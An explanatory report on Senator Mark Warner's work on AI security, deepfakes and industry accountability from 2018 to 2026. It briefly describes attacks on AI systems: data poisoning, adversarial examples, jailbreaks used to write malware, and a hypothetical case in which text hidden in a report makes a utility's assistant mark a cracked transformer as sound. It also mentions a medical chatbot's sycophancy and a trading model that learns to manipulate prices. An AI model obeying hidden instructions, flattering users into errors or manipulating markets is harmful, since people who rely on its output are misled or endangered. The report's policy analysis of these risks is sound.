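# Senator Mark Warner's Work on AI Security, Deepfakes and Industry Accountability

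## Warner's role and his first demands on AI companies, 2018–2023

Mark Warner is a Democratic senator from Virginia who was previously a telecommunications entrepreneur and then the state's governor. He became vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee in 2017, chaired it from 2021 to 2025, and has been its vice chair again since. His work on artificial intelligence grew out of the committee's investigation of Russian interference in the 2016 election. It began with deepfakes, which are realistic images, audio or video of a person made or altered with AI, and then widened to the security of AI systems themselves. For years he mostly asked companies to make voluntary promises and keep them. By 2026 he was sponsoring legislation to give the government access to the most advanced models before their release.

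The committee oversees the US intelligence agencies, including the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA). It also drafts the annual Intelligence Authorization Act, which authorizes the agencies' funding and includes members' instructions about new threats. This gives Warner classified briefings and a bill he can use each year to propose legislation, but no authority over AI companies.

Through 2023, Warner made most of his requests to AI companies by letter. A company can answer a senator's letter fully, answer it vaguely or ignore it, and the only penalty is publicity. At a hearing, executives have to respond in public, and a committee, though not a single senator, can subpoena those who stay away. Only legislation can impose binding requirements, and a bill ordinarily needs to pass both chambers and be signed by the president.

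### Early work on deepfakes

The legal study *Deep Fakes*, in the California Law Review, distinguishes the harm deepfakes do to individuals, such as exploitation and sabotage, from the harm they do to society, such as manipulated elections. It also describes a "liar's dividend," which means that a guilty person can more easily dismiss a real recording once people know that anyone can fake one.

Warner took up the problem in July 2018 in a draft white paper, *Potential Policy Proposals for Regulation of Social Media and Technology Firms*. He presented it as a list of options for Congress and included objections to most of them. Techdirt, in *Senator Mark Warner Lays Out Ideas For Regulating Internet Platforms* (2018), disagreed with much of the list but credited its drafters with thinking about consequences.

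The deepfake option concerned Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which shields platforms from most liability for what their users post. Under Warner's proposal, a victim would first sue the user who posted the fake and win a judgment that it was, for instance, defamatory. The victim would then send the judgment to the platform, which would become liable if it failed to stop the same content from being posted again. Warner argued that platforms could do this with perceptual hashing, a fingerprinting technique they already used to recognize known child abuse images. He called platforms the "least-cost avoiders" of the harm, an economics term for those who can prevent a harm at the lowest cost.

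He conceded that platforms afraid of liability might also take down satire, but argued that a court would already have ruled on the content, which is much more legal process than a copyright takedown notice involves. Requiring a court ruling also makes the remedy slow. The victim has to find the defendant and the court needs time to hear the case, so the remedy would do little against an anonymous foreign account that posts a fake a week before an election.

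Warner next wrote to the companies on October 2, 2019, mainly out of concern about elections. He and Marco Rubio, a Republican member of the committee, sent letters to 11 platforms, including Facebook, Twitter, YouTube, Imgur and Twitch. Warner's office listed their seven questions in *Warner, Rubio Express Concern over Growing Threat Posed by Deepfakes* (2019). The senators asked whether each company allowed intentionally misleading synthetic media, whether it could detect such material, and whether outside researchers could study an archive of it. They also asked how the company would handle a victim's complaint and keep its recommendation algorithms from promoting a fake. They urged the platforms to agree on common standards and complained of "limited progress" despite numerous meetings and public testimony.

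Congress did legislate that December, though not on the platforms. An intelligence authorization covering three years went through the Senate inside the annual defense bill, by 86 votes to 8, as Warner's office reported in *Burr, Warner Praise House and Senate Passage of Three-Year Intel Authorization Act* (2019). The law firm WilmerHale, in *First Federal Legislation on Deepfakes Signed Into Law* (2019), picked out three provisions:

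- The Director of National Intelligence had six months to report on how foreign governments were using, or could use, deepfakes.
- The government had to notify Congress of foreign deepfake campaigns aimed at US elections.
- A prize competition would encourage research on detection.

The statute, which GovInfo publishes, creates a duty to notify only when there is credible information of an attempt and the government can attribute it to a foreign state, entity or individual. The duty does not cover a fake that an American makes of a neighbor or a candidate.

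Warner's contribution to this is hard to isolate. He was vice chair of the Senate committee, and the explanatory statement in the Congressional Record (2019) describes the act as the product of negotiation between that committee and its House counterpart. But an amendment filed with the House Rules Committee (2019) in July already had nearly the same language on the report, and the House's intelligence bill, in BillSponsor's copy, already included a deepfakes prize. Warner helped carry the provisions into law, but House members have at least as good a claim to drafting them.

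### The April 2023 letters

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Warner turned his attention from the platforms that spread synthetic content to the companies whose models produce it. On April 26, 2023, his office announced letters to the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Apple, Stability AI, Midjourney, Scale AI and Percipient.ai (*Warner Calls on AI Companies to Prioritize Security and Prevent Malicious Misuse*, 2023).

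In his letter of April 26, 2023, Warner argued that AI has security weaknesses that differ from ordinary software bugs, and he named three. The first was the data supply chain, because a developer who trains a model on material from many sources may not know where it came from or whether it is accurate. The second was data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the training data so that the model learns something false or harmful. The third was adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model err, such as a picture altered slightly so that an image classifier mislabels it. He added that people had repeatedly bypassed the rules of public chatbots and used them to write malware and phishing messages.

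Warner then asked sixteen questions, with answers due by May 26. Some were so broad that a company could answer them with a paragraph of public relations, such as the request for "an overview of your company's security approach". Others were harder to evade. Warner asked whether third parties tested the company's systems, whether customers received accurate documentation of the training data, and how the company would alert businesses that had built on its model after a security incident. He asked about defenses against prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions that an attacker has hidden in text it reads. He also asked whether the company used the AI risk framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency.

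The letter and the press release treat outside access differently. The release, which PC Patriot ran in full as *Sen. Warner calls on AI companies to prioritize security*, mentions limits on third-party access that "undermine the ability to evaluate model fitness", a concern that outsiders cannot check a model without access to it. In the letter, Warner asked what limits the company enforced on third-party access and how it monitored for non-compliant use, which reads more like a question about keeping abusers out. CyberScoop reported that Warner's staff had used AI to write most of the release, which may explain the difference.

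Anthropic told CyberScoop that it would respond in "due course", while several other recipients did not immediately comment. None of the ten appears to have published its answers, so people outside Warner's office cannot judge whether the letters changed any of the companies' practices. Warner had told the companies that "some level of regulation is necessary" beyond the industry's own promises.

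### The White House commitments and Warner's reply

On July 21, 2023, the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight. On safety, the companies promised to have internal and outside testers probe their models for dangerous abilities (red-teaming), and to share information about risks with each other and with governments. On security, they promised to guard unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, and to reward outsiders who report flaws. They also agreed to develop watermarks or similar labels for AI-generated audio and images, publish reports on what their models can and cannot do, prioritize research on bias and privacy, and build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

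The document set no penalty and gave nobody the job of checking compliance. Where a commitment mentioned particular models, it covered only generative models more powerful overall than GPT-4, Claude 2 and anything else then released, so on the day of the announcement it applied to no model that the public could use.

Warner's first response was mild. In his *Statement of U.S. Sen. Mark R. Warner on White House Action* (2023), he called the commitments "a step in the right direction" and repeated that some regulation had to follow. Three days later he wrote to President Biden with specific complaints, which his office published in *Warner Calls on Biden Administration to Remain Engaged in AI Regulation* (2023). He wanted all the commitments to cover less capable models too, because they are more widely used and so are misused most often. He also thought openly released models needed similar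 precautions before release.

He also wanted companies to make "lightweight" commitments to protect consumers. They would use their development practices, license terms and monitoring to prevent non-consensual intimate images, social scoring (rating people on their behavior) and some real-time facial recognition, and to keep their AI from helping with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical agents.

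According to the letter, AI vendors had "confided" that they would not know how best to tell the government about a suspected intrusion or a foreign actor using their tools to refine malware. Warner pointed to a provision in the pending intelligence bill that would have the president draw up a strategy for dealing with vendors and researchers on such risks. He returned to the problem in the Secure AI Act of 2024.

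On August 16, 2023, Warner took the same points to the companies in a set of letters. *Warner Calls on AI Companies to Ramp Up Safety & Security Measures* (2023), from his office, lists 13 recipients: the seven signatories, whom he asked to go further, and six companies that had not signed. He asked the non-signatories five questions, chiefly whether they were talking to the administration, whether they already did what the commitments describe, and whether they would promise more. He also told the signatories that the July commitments "memorialize" many of those he had sought in April. That overstates what he sought in the April letter, which mostly asked what companies were doing and seldom told them to do anything.

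Some of the six later joined the voluntary commitments. The White House announced a second round on September 12, 2023 (*Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023) and added Apple in 2024 (*Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment*, 2024).

| Company | April 2023 letter | Warner's request in August 2023 | Joined the commitments |
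|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Yes | Go further | July 2023 |
| Amazon, Inflection AI | No | Go further | July 2023 |
| Scale AI, Stability AI | Yes | Join | September 2023 |
| Apple | Yes | Join | July 2024 |
| Midjourney | Yes | Join | Not by July 2024 |
| Databricks, Mistral AI | No | Join | Not by July 2024 |
| Percipient.ai | Yes | No letter | Not by July 2024 |

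Scale AI and Stability AI signed the September commitments within four weeks of Warner's August letter, but no public evidence connects the two events. The other six companies in that round (Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir and Salesforce) had received no August letter from him, which suggests that the White House was recruiting companies independently. The September commitments cover the same ground as July's and don't address his requests on intimate images, social scoring or facial recognition. As with the April letters, no company seems to have published a reply.

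That same month, Warner wrote to Google about a single product, Med-PaLM 2, a medical chatbot that Google had been testing with customers including the Mayo Clinic. His office published his 12 questions of August 8 in *Warner Urges Google to Protect Patients and Ensure Ethical Deployment* (2023). He cited Google's own finding that the model's answers contained more inaccurate or irrelevant information than physicians' answers did. He asked whether Google had tested for sycophancy, the tendency of a model to confirm what the user already believes, since the model might agree with a doctor's wrong hunch instead of correcting it. He also asked whether the model could leak patient records it had memorized, and whether patients knew about its use and could refuse it. These questions are much more pointed than April's, probably because he had a named product, published research and a hospital in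 Arlington, Virginia, that belonged to Mayo's network.

### The lesson Warner drew from social media

The letters reflect Warner's view that Congress had waited until social media platforms were everywhere and should not wait again with AI. In the 2018 white paper, he wrote that government "has failed to adapt" to social media, and that the products' rapid growth had obscured their creators' failure to foresee harm. He repeated the second point almost word for word in the April 2023 letters, this time as a warning about AI.

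The history of his Honest Ads Act supports him. The bill would extend the disclaimer rules for political ads on television, on radio and in print to online ads. It was already on the list of options in 2018. A month before the presidential election, his office reported in *Warner Urges Facebook, Twitter, & Google to Reinforce Efforts* (2020) that he was asking the three companies to adopt the bill's requirements voluntarily. In August 2023 his office still listed it among the bills he had introduced.

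Being late to regulate social media does not show that early rules for AI would be good, however. Rules carry fixed costs, such as audits, documentation and security staff, that Google can absorb but a start-up may not be able to. A law meant to discipline the largest firms can therefore protect them from competitors. Warner was aware of the risk of concentration. In 2018 he warned that companies with large existing data sets might have "potentially insuperable" advantages, and his proposal to open platform data to researchers applied only to platforms above a certain size. Yet in 2023 he asked that all eight AI commitments extend to less capable models. The objection is strongest there, because a small developer that publishes its model's weights cannot monitor what strangers do with copies on their own computers. It is much weaker against a narrow duty, such as keeping a company's own image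 service from producing sexual pictures of real people.

Early rules can also target the wrong harm. The R Street Institute's *R Sheet on Deep Fakes* (2019) warned that a rush to make platforms liable would do little about the problems unique to deepfakes and would damage internet services that rely on legal protection. Warner's record gives this some support. The 2019 law dealt with foreign governments and elections. None of his 16 questions in April 2023 mentioned intimate images, but by July they were first on his list of abuses to prevent. A statute based on his concerns in April could easily have left them out. Requirements to test models, report incidents and let outsiders examine a system are less prone to that mistake because they do not depend on Congress predicting the next abuse.

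## Tracking AI security failures and guarding elections, 2024

After Warner's 2023 letters, the government still had no regular way to learn that an AI system had failed or been attacked, and nobody outside the companies could tell whether they were keeping their promises. In 2024 he tried to fix the first problem with a bill. To address the second, he wrote more letters, this time about a pledge on election deepfakes, and published the replies.

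### How ordinary software flaws get a number

A security flaw found in ordinary software normally gets a public identifier on the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US civilian cyber defense agency, sponsors the list. One of the best-known entries is CVE-2021-44228, a flaw in the Log4j logging library that organizations around the world rushed to fix in December 2021. NIST adds the entries to its National Vulnerability Database (NVD), with details such as a severity score and the affected versions. A hospital's security software can then check its programs against the database, so staff know which patches to install first.

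This works because the flaw is in a particular version of a product, other people can reproduce it, and the vendor can remove it in the next version. Weaknesses in AI models often meet none of these conditions. A model's behavior comes from billions of learned numbers, so there may be no faulty line of code to patch. A prompt that makes a chatbot reveal confidential data may work on one attempt in ten, then stop working when the company updates the model without telling anyone. Retraining may make an attack succeed less often without ruling it out. *The Secure Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, Warner and Tillis's summary of their bill, cites NIST's view that AI systems are more opaque than other software and that their behavior is harder to reproduce and their failures harder to predict.

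The existing catalogs can handle some AI flaws, though, because they are ordinary software bugs. A bug in the program that delivers a model's answers to users, for example, can be traced to a faulty line of code and patched.

### The Secure AI Act

Warner introduced the Secure AI Act on May 1, 2024, with Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican who chaired the Senate Cybersecurity Caucus with him. The bill, which the U.S. Senate published as the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), defines two kinds of event:

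- An AI security incident makes it easier for a third party to extract information about a system's behavior or characteristics, or to manipulate the system so as to undermine its confidentiality, integrity or availability.
- An AI safety incident raises the risk that a system's operation will cause physical or psychological harm, or will endanger life, health, property or the environment. It needs no attacker.

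Both definitions require only increased risk, not actual damage, so they include near misses, which Warner's office specifically mentioned in *Warner, Tillis Introduce Legislation to Advance Security of Artificial Intelligence Ecosystem* (2024). They are also very broad. Read literally, the security definition covers a graduate student who publishes a method for probing how a chatbot behaves, since the method helps third parties extract information about it. The bill left NIST to filter out such cases by deciding whether an incident presented a "material" risk.

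The bill defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a third party could exploit, and gives four examples. Two of them, data poisoning and evasion attacks (the use of adversarial examples), had appeared in Warner's April 2023 letter. The other two are privacy-based attacks, which extract sensitive information such as the training data, and "abuse attacks", NIST's term for planting false information in a web page or document that an AI system will later read.

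NIST and CISA would have had 180 days to start adapting the NVD and the CVE list to AI vulnerabilities "to the greatest extent practicable". They would have had to develop other procedures for vulnerabilities that did not fit. CISA would also have convened companies and experts on risks in the AI supply chain, including poorly documented training data, large open datasets that many developers share, and reliance on remote or foreign workers to label data and rate models' answers.

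NIST, working with CISA, would separately have had a year to build the incident database and open it to the public. Companies, public bodies, civil society groups and academics could have submitted confirmed or suspected incidents, and NIST would have added others from public reports.

Suppose a regional electric utility uses an AI assistant to read contractors' inspection reports and schedule repairs. Someone hides an instruction in white text in one report, and the assistant marks a cracked transformer as sound. An engineer happens to notice the crack and takes the transformer out of service before anyone gets hurt.

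The event would meet both definitions, because an outsider manipulated the system and the result endangered property and possibly lives. The utility could report it to NIST confidentially. NIST would decide whether to include it, and would give it priority because it involved critical infrastructure. If the assistant's vendor and an outside researcher reported the same attack, NIST would link all three reports under one identifier. The public entry would name the utility only if the utility agreed.

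The weakness behind the incident would go into the catalogs. If the assistant's developer had carelessly given contractors' text the same authority as the utility's own instructions, the developer could change the software, and an ordinary CVE entry would be enough. But if the model itself tends to follow instructions wherever they appear in its input, there may be no fixed version to install, and CISA and NIST would need the new procedures, whose details the bill did not specify. Researchers could meanwhile try to reproduce the attack on an NSA test-bed if the model's owner consented.

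All of this depends on somebody making the first report. The utility could instead drop the contractor, change a setting and tell nobody.

### Support for the bill and the limits of voluntary reporting

Warner's office published three endorsements with the bill. IBM liked that the bill built on existing voluntary programs but urged Congress to fund them adequately. Funding was a real concern because NIST had sharply slowed its analysis of new NVD entries in February 2024 and a backlog was growing, yet the bill gave both agencies more work without authorizing money for it. ITI, a technology trade association, praised the voluntary standards and the cooperation on supply chains. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, argued that developers had much to learn from each other about safety and should start sharing what they knew.

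House Democrats Deborah Ross and Don Beyer introduced a companion bill in September. In the announcement from Ross's office, Beyer argued that incident reports would help developers fix vulnerabilities quickly.

Warner and Tillis cited aviation as an industry in which incident reporting had strengthened the safety culture. US airlines must report accidents and serious incidents to the National Transportation Safety Board, and pilots who confidentially report their own mistakes to NASA get some protection from penalties. But the Secure AI Act neither required companies to report incidents nor protected those that did. A company that reported an incident could still be sued if customers identified the company, and the bill set no penalty for not reporting.

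A separate 2022 law directs CISA to make operators of critical infrastructure report substantial cyber incidents, and the bill included an instruction not to duplicate it. That law probably would not cover most AI developers, or a near miss like the utility's.

The companies with the most embarrassing failures would have had the most reason not to report them, so nobody could have used the database to estimate how often AI systems fail. But one victim's report of a new method of attack could still have helped others defend themselves against it, even if most victims reported nothing.

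### What became law

The Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee. The bill, including its proposed database and changes to the catalogs, lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. AGORA, a Georgetown University archive of AI laws and policies, lists the *Secure A.I. Act* (2024) as defunct.

The Secure AI Act's provisions on the AI Security Center survived because Warner could put them in another bill. As chairman, he sent the committee's annual intelligence bill to the full Senate on June 3, 2024 (U.S. Senate, *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2025*, 2024). Section 505 copied those provisions almost word for word (AGORA, *Intelligence Authorization Act FY 2025, Title V, Section 505*, 2024). That December, Congress passed a shorter version in the annual defense bill, as section 6504 of the *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2025* (2025).

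| Provision | Secure AI Act, May 2024 | Committee bill, June 2024 | Section 6504, as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance against attacks on AI systems | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Promoting secure use of AI in national security systems and by defense contractors | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Subsidized test-bed for outside researchers | Yes | Yes | No |
| Researchers' access to proprietary models, if vendors consent | Yes | Yes | No |
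| Coordination with NIST's AI Safety Institute | Yes | Yes | No |
| Limit on closing the center | No | No | Three years, then six months' notice |

All three texts would have the NSA "establish" the center, but it already existed. The Associated Press' *NSA starts AI security center with eye on China and Russia* (2023) reports that General Paul Nakasone, then the agency's director, announced it on September 28, 2023. That was seven months before Warner introduced his bill. Nakasone placed the center in the NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, where the law later required it to be. By the time Congress acted, the center had published its first unclassified guidance, on deploying AI systems securely, according to Federal News Network's *Here are the key tech workforce provisions in the 2025 intel authorization* (2024).

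Section 6504 therefore mainly gave an existing office some protection. The NSA cannot close the office before late December 2027, and must explain its reasons to the intelligence committees at least six months before closing it. Without such a law, an agency director can abolish an office that a predecessor created.

The test-bed would have been the larger change. Academics and companies could have studied proprietary models in a secure environment at a subsidized price, and the NSA could have restricted publication of their findings only to protect classified or proprietary information. Vendors could have refused to take part, although the bill allowed the NSA to offer them incentives in contracts. The test-bed was the closest Warner's 2024 legislation came to outside testing of commercial models. His Secure AI Development Act of 2026 would require that the NSA itself be given access.

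On September 29, 2026, President Trump ordered the government to replace the term "artificial intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), and the NSA's website now calls the center the *Super Intelligence Security Center*. On October 20, 2026, the center joined NIST, CISA and others in releasing guidance on preparing for incidents during the training and evaluation of AI systems, as the NSA (2026) announced. Such incidents would have fit the Secure AI Act's definitions, but guidance does not create a common place to report them.

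### The election accord

Twenty technology companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, TikTok and X, signed a pledge against the deceptive use of AI in elections at the Munich Security Conference on February 16, 2024 (AI Elections Accord, *Technology Industry to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections*, 2024). Warner and Lindsey Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, endorsed the pledge the same day (Warner and Graham, *Statement of U.S. Sens. Mark R. Warner and Lindsey Graham*, 2024).

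The pledge covered convincing AI-generated audio, video and images that impersonate candidates or election officials, or mislead people about when, where and how to vote. It did not cover written text. The full version, the Munich Security Conference's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024), sets out eight steps. The companies promised to develop watermarks and other ways to show where content came from, assess their models for election risks, and look for deceptive content on their platforms and respond to it. They also promised to share methods with each other, publish their policies, consult outside experts and help educate the public.

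Much of the pledge's wording was noncommittal, with companies "seeking to detect" fakes and "working toward" attaching machine-readable labels. The pledge excluded research models and models sold mainly to businesses, and it ran only through 2024. Like the 2023 White House commitments, it made nobody responsible for checking compliance.

CyberScoop reported that by May, policymakers and researchers were complaining of too little concrete action. On May 14, Warner wrote to 26 signatories and gave them ten days to answer nine questions, which his office published in *Senate Intel Chairman Pushes Companies to Follow Through On Commitments* (2024). He asked whether each company attached provenance data to its output and whether its license terms required business customers to do the same. He also asked how many people had engaged with its public education work, how victims of impersonation could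 report a fake, and whether it would join a common database of content that broke the rules.

These questions were harder to answer with generalities than most of those from April 2023, because the companies had made specific public promises and Warner could ask what they had done about each one.

### The replies and the September hearing

Warner released the replies on August 7, in *Chairman Warner Shares Responses from AI Companies on Efforts to Crack Down* (2024). His office listed 20 companies that answered and four that did not: Gen, Inflection, NetApp and Nota. Washington Technology's *Major tech companies pledge efforts to monitor AI-based content* (2024) counted 19 replies at the time. ElevenLabs, a voice-cloning company, is on the office's list but not on the one the trade publication MeriTalk printed, so its reply may have arrived late. LinkedIn and GitHub, which Microsoft owns,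 appear on neither list.

Some replies contained checkable facts. Google told Warner that it had been the first technology company to require disclosure of synthetic content in election ads, and Amazon said that it watermarked the output of its Titan image generator. Makanju (2024), OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, described the company's work on provenance tools and conceded that all such techniques have limitations. X was much less specific, writing that its safety teams "remain alert" to attempts at manipulation but not describing how they detected them.

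Warner credited the companies with having policies against misuse and testing their models before release. But he found "a very concerning lack of specificity and resourcing on enforcement of those policies". Few companies gave victims of impersonation a clear way to report a fake and get help. The companies also had no robust, standardized way to share information about fakes, and they had done little to prepare local media and election officials.

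A later review by the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, supports much of this. *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) rated the companies using their replies to Warner, their progress updates on the pledge's website, and their answers to the center's own questions in December 2024. On average, the replies to Warner addressed 75 percent of the pledge's eight commitments. About 85 percent of the companies gave Warner some information, while fewer than half filed an update on the pledge's website.

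The ratings measure disclosure better than protection. The Brennan Center accepted the companies' statements as true because it had no means of auditing them. According to the appendix, *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), 65.5 percent of the lowest ratings went to companies that had not filed a report. Companies could therefore score badly for good work they didn't report, or score well with a detailed letter even if they had done little.

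On September 18, 2024, the Intelligence Committee held a public hearing on foreign threats to the election. Kent Walker of Google's parent company Alphabet, Brad Smith of Microsoft and Nick Clegg of Meta testified. X, which had given one of the vaguest replies to Warner's questions, did not send a witness. Smith warned that the 48 hours before the vote would be the most dangerous, and gave the example of Slovakia, where a fake recording had spread just before the 2023 election. Because 48 hours is too short for an exchange of letters with a senator, Warner's question about sharing information between platforms was more urgent than most of his others.

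### The evidence from 2024 and the demands for 2026

AI deception in the 2024 campaign included robocalls in which a domestic actor used voice-cloning software to impersonate President Biden during the New Hampshire primary, and manipulated media that Russian actors used to smear a vice-presidential candidate. Warner later judged that these efforts had "largely failed" to meaningfully affect the elections. The Brennan Center also found no direct evidence that AI-generated disinformation had changed the outcome of a major election, though it argued that fakes were already damaging the information voters rely on.

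This is evidence against the more alarming predictions about the 2024 election, but weaker evidence about later elections, because the tools have improved a great deal since. It does not show that the pledge worked. The New Hampshire calls came in January, before the companies signed anything, and nobody knows how many later fakes their safeguards stopped.

The commitments expired at the end of 2024. Just Security, a law and policy journal, called them an admirable start but noted that they lacked concrete benchmarks. In 2026 the election security group Verified Voting asked technology companies to commit to the pledge for future elections.

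Warner renewed his demands on March 16, 2026, ahead of the midterms, and his office published them in *Warner Pushes Tech Companies to Take Action Against Deepfakes, Maliciously Manipulated Media* (2026). He wrote to 17 companies, including several that had not signed in 2024, such as Midjourney, Canva, Reddit and Bluesky. This time he sent a list of measures instead of questions. He wanted AI companies to add visible watermarks, share their detection methods with platforms, and run rapid-response channels where news organizations could check suspicious media. He wanted platforms to screen uploads for provenance data, look for impersonation campaigns and contact the victims, and keep a public database of election fakes that broke their rules.

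The week before, the National Republican Senatorial Committee had released AI-generated videos of a sitting senator and a Senate candidate. Unlike an anonymous robocall, a fake that a party committee publishes under its own name can be traced to its maker without a detection tool. A platform that takes it down will also face accusations of favoring the other party. Warner's measures would help most with anonymous fakes.

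The letter set no deadline and asked only for a public commitment. Warner called voluntary efforts like the 2024 pledge "no substitute for comprehensive federal legislation", but also some of the only meaningful protections in place before the midterms.

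## Bills on deepfakes, labels and chatbots, 2023–2026

While Warner was writing to companies, he also backed bills that would turn some of his requests into law. Four of them concern deepfakes in financial markets, children's use of chatbots, labels on AI content, and sexual images. None appears to have become law by early December 2026. Any that Congress does not pass before its term ends in January 2027 will lapse.

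### Deepfakes in financial markets

In May 2023, an AI-generated photo of an explosion near the Pentagon spread online and caused a dip in the stock market, according to Warner's office in *Warner, Schatz, Curtis Introduce Bipartisan Legislation To Provide More Transparency* (2026). That December, Warner and John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, introduced a bill to prepare regulators for such hoaxes.

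The U.S. Senate's *Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction Act* (2023) would place most of its new duties on the Financial Stability Oversight Council, which brings together the main federal financial regulators under the Treasury secretary. The council would have 180 days to report on AI threats to financial stability and on gaps in the regulators' rules. After congressional committees commented, it would recommend changes to each regulator. Under existing law, a regulator can decline such a recommendation if it explains why, so much of the bill would bind banks and traders only if their regulators chose to act.

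One of the bill's two directly applicable provisions would triple the maximum civil penalty for securities violations that involve "machine-manipulated media", a term the bill borrows from the 2019 intelligence act. Warner's office (2023) said the higher penalties would apply whenever someone uses AI to break securities rules, which is broader than the bill's text.

The other provision deals with intent. Suppose a trading firm's model learns that it can move a price by placing large orders and canceling them. A trader who did this on purpose would be committing illegal manipulation, but here nobody at the firm planned it, and a model has no intent that a court can examine. The bill would treat whoever deployed the model as having had the required state of mind unless they had taken reasonable steps to prevent the conduct, so in effect the firm would have to show that it had taken those steps.

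The Banking Committee held a hearing on the bill in January 2024, the last action listed in LegiScan's *US SB3554*. Warner said in July 2026 that he would reintroduce it, and he and Kennedy did so on August 6, according to the U.S. Senate's *Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction Act* (2026). It went to the Banking Committee again. The new version would also give the Securities and Exchange Commission 180 days to write rules on how brokers, dealers and securities issuers test, monitor and limit their AI, according to *FAIRR Act*, a summary by the bill-tracking service PRIA.

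### Children and AI companions

Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the GUARD Act on October 28, 2025, with Warner among 19 cosponsors from both parties. Warner's press release, which ARLnow published as *Warner Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Children*, overstates his role by calling the legislation "authored by Sen. Warner". The Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously and sent an amended version to the full Senate on May 11, 2026. No floor vote appears to have followed.

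The amended *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would apply to anyone who offers a chatbot to the public. Its strictest rules concern AI companions, chatbots that simulate a lasting relationship or emotional interaction with the user. A company offering one would have to require an account, check that the user is an adult and shut out minors. Asking for a birth date would not be enough. The company could check an identity document, or rely on age information that a bank, app store or operating system had already taken from such a document. It would have to freeze existing accounts until their owners passed the check, and repeat the check periodically.

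Every public chatbot, companion or not, would have to disclose at the start of each conversation that it is an AI system. It could not claim to be human or a licensed professional such as a therapist.

The US attorney general could seek up to $250,000 for each violation, and state attorneys general could seek court orders. The bill would also make it a crime to offer a chatbot while knowing or recklessly disregarding that it engages minors in sexually explicit conduct, or induces them to commit suicide, self-harm or violence. Fines for these crimes would also be up to $250,000.

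The original version required age checks for every chatbot, but the committee narrowed the requirement to companion chatbots. The definition of a companion is still loose. A general-purpose assistant that remembers a teenager's earlier messages about a breakup and responds warmly to new ones might qualify, so a cautious company could decide to check every user's age.

The House has taken a milder approach. On June 29, 2026, it passed the KIDS Act, which includes a requirement that chatbots tell minors they are talking to AI, according to Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026). States have also been passing their own safeguards for minors, according to PYMNTS's *States Move Ahead with AI Safeguards for Minors* (2026). The GUARD Act would leave in place any state law that protects users at least as well as it does.

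### How a label travels, and how it gets lost

In June 2026, Warner, Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, and John Curtis, a Utah Republican, introduced a bill to require labels on AI-generated audio, video and images. It revives an earlier proposal, according to Music Business Worldwide's *US senators revive bill that would force AI-generated audio, video and images* (2026). Schatz is the lead sponsor, and the bill was referred to the Commerce Committee, according to the U.S. Senate's record of the bill (2026).

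The U.S. Senate's *AI Labeling Act of 2026* would require companies whose systems generate images, audio or video to add a clear, noticeable disclosure and a machine-readable record of the system, its version, and the date and time. Both requirements would apply only where AI has changed the meaning of the content and a reasonable person would think the result was real, so a cartoon dragon, for example, would not need a label. Text would also be exempt, although the Authors Guild endorsed the bill as a response to synthetic books and articles. Chatbots would have to identify themselves as such.

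A machine-readable record can be stored as metadata, which is information kept in the file alongside the picture. Under C2PA, the most widely used industry standard, the generator records how it made the image, calculates a short fingerprint from the image data, and signs both with a cryptographic key. Software that later opens the file recalculates the fingerprint and checks the signature, and the check fails if anyone has altered the image or the record. But the record is easy to lose. A screenshot creates a new file without it, and platforms often discard metadata when they compress an upload.

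A watermark is harder to lose than metadata because it is made of tiny changes to the picture or sound itself, which people do not notice. It can survive a screenshot or moderate compression, but it holds much less information, and only a detector built for that watermark can read it. Heavy editing, or passing the image through another AI model, can erase it. Visible labels need no detector, but anyone can crop them out.

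The bill would require platforms with at least 10 million monthly US users, or revenue above $1.5 billion, to show users that labeled content is AI-generated. These platforms could not remove a file's record, even when passing the file to another platform. They would not have to search for fakes that arrive without a record.

The anti-circumvention rule is meant for people who remove or forge labels deliberately. It bans three things:

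- adding false information about where content came from, in a way likely to deceive;
- knowingly distributing, for financial benefit, AI content without its label or real content with a false one;
- making or offering tools designed and promoted for removing or faking labels.

The ban on false labels matters because of the liar's dividend, which the bill defines and directs platforms to combat. Without the ban, a politician caught on a genuine recording could have an aide label it AI-generated.

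The rule has a large gap because someone who screenshots a fake of a neighbor and reposts it without the label, out of spite and for free, seems to break none of the three bans. The same seems true of someone who runs an openly published model at home and deletes its watermarking code. The rule would do more against businesses, such as a website that sells watermark removal.

The Federal Trade Commission would enforce the labeling duties. Federal and state attorneys general could sue over circumvention for up to $25,000 per violation, and AI companies and platforms harmed by it could also sue. People deceived or defamed by an unlabeled fake could not sue under the bill. The bill still goes well beyond the voluntary 2024 election accord.

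### The SAFE AI Act

Warner introduced the SAFE AI Act on July 21, 2026, as part of a package of AI bills. It had no cosponsors at introduction, and FastDemocracy's page on the bill (2026) shows only its referral to the Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee. In a Senate speech that day, which Warner's office (2026) published, he said the legislation would check that AI models "cannot generate" sexual images of children, or of adults who have not consented, but the bill's text does not go that far.

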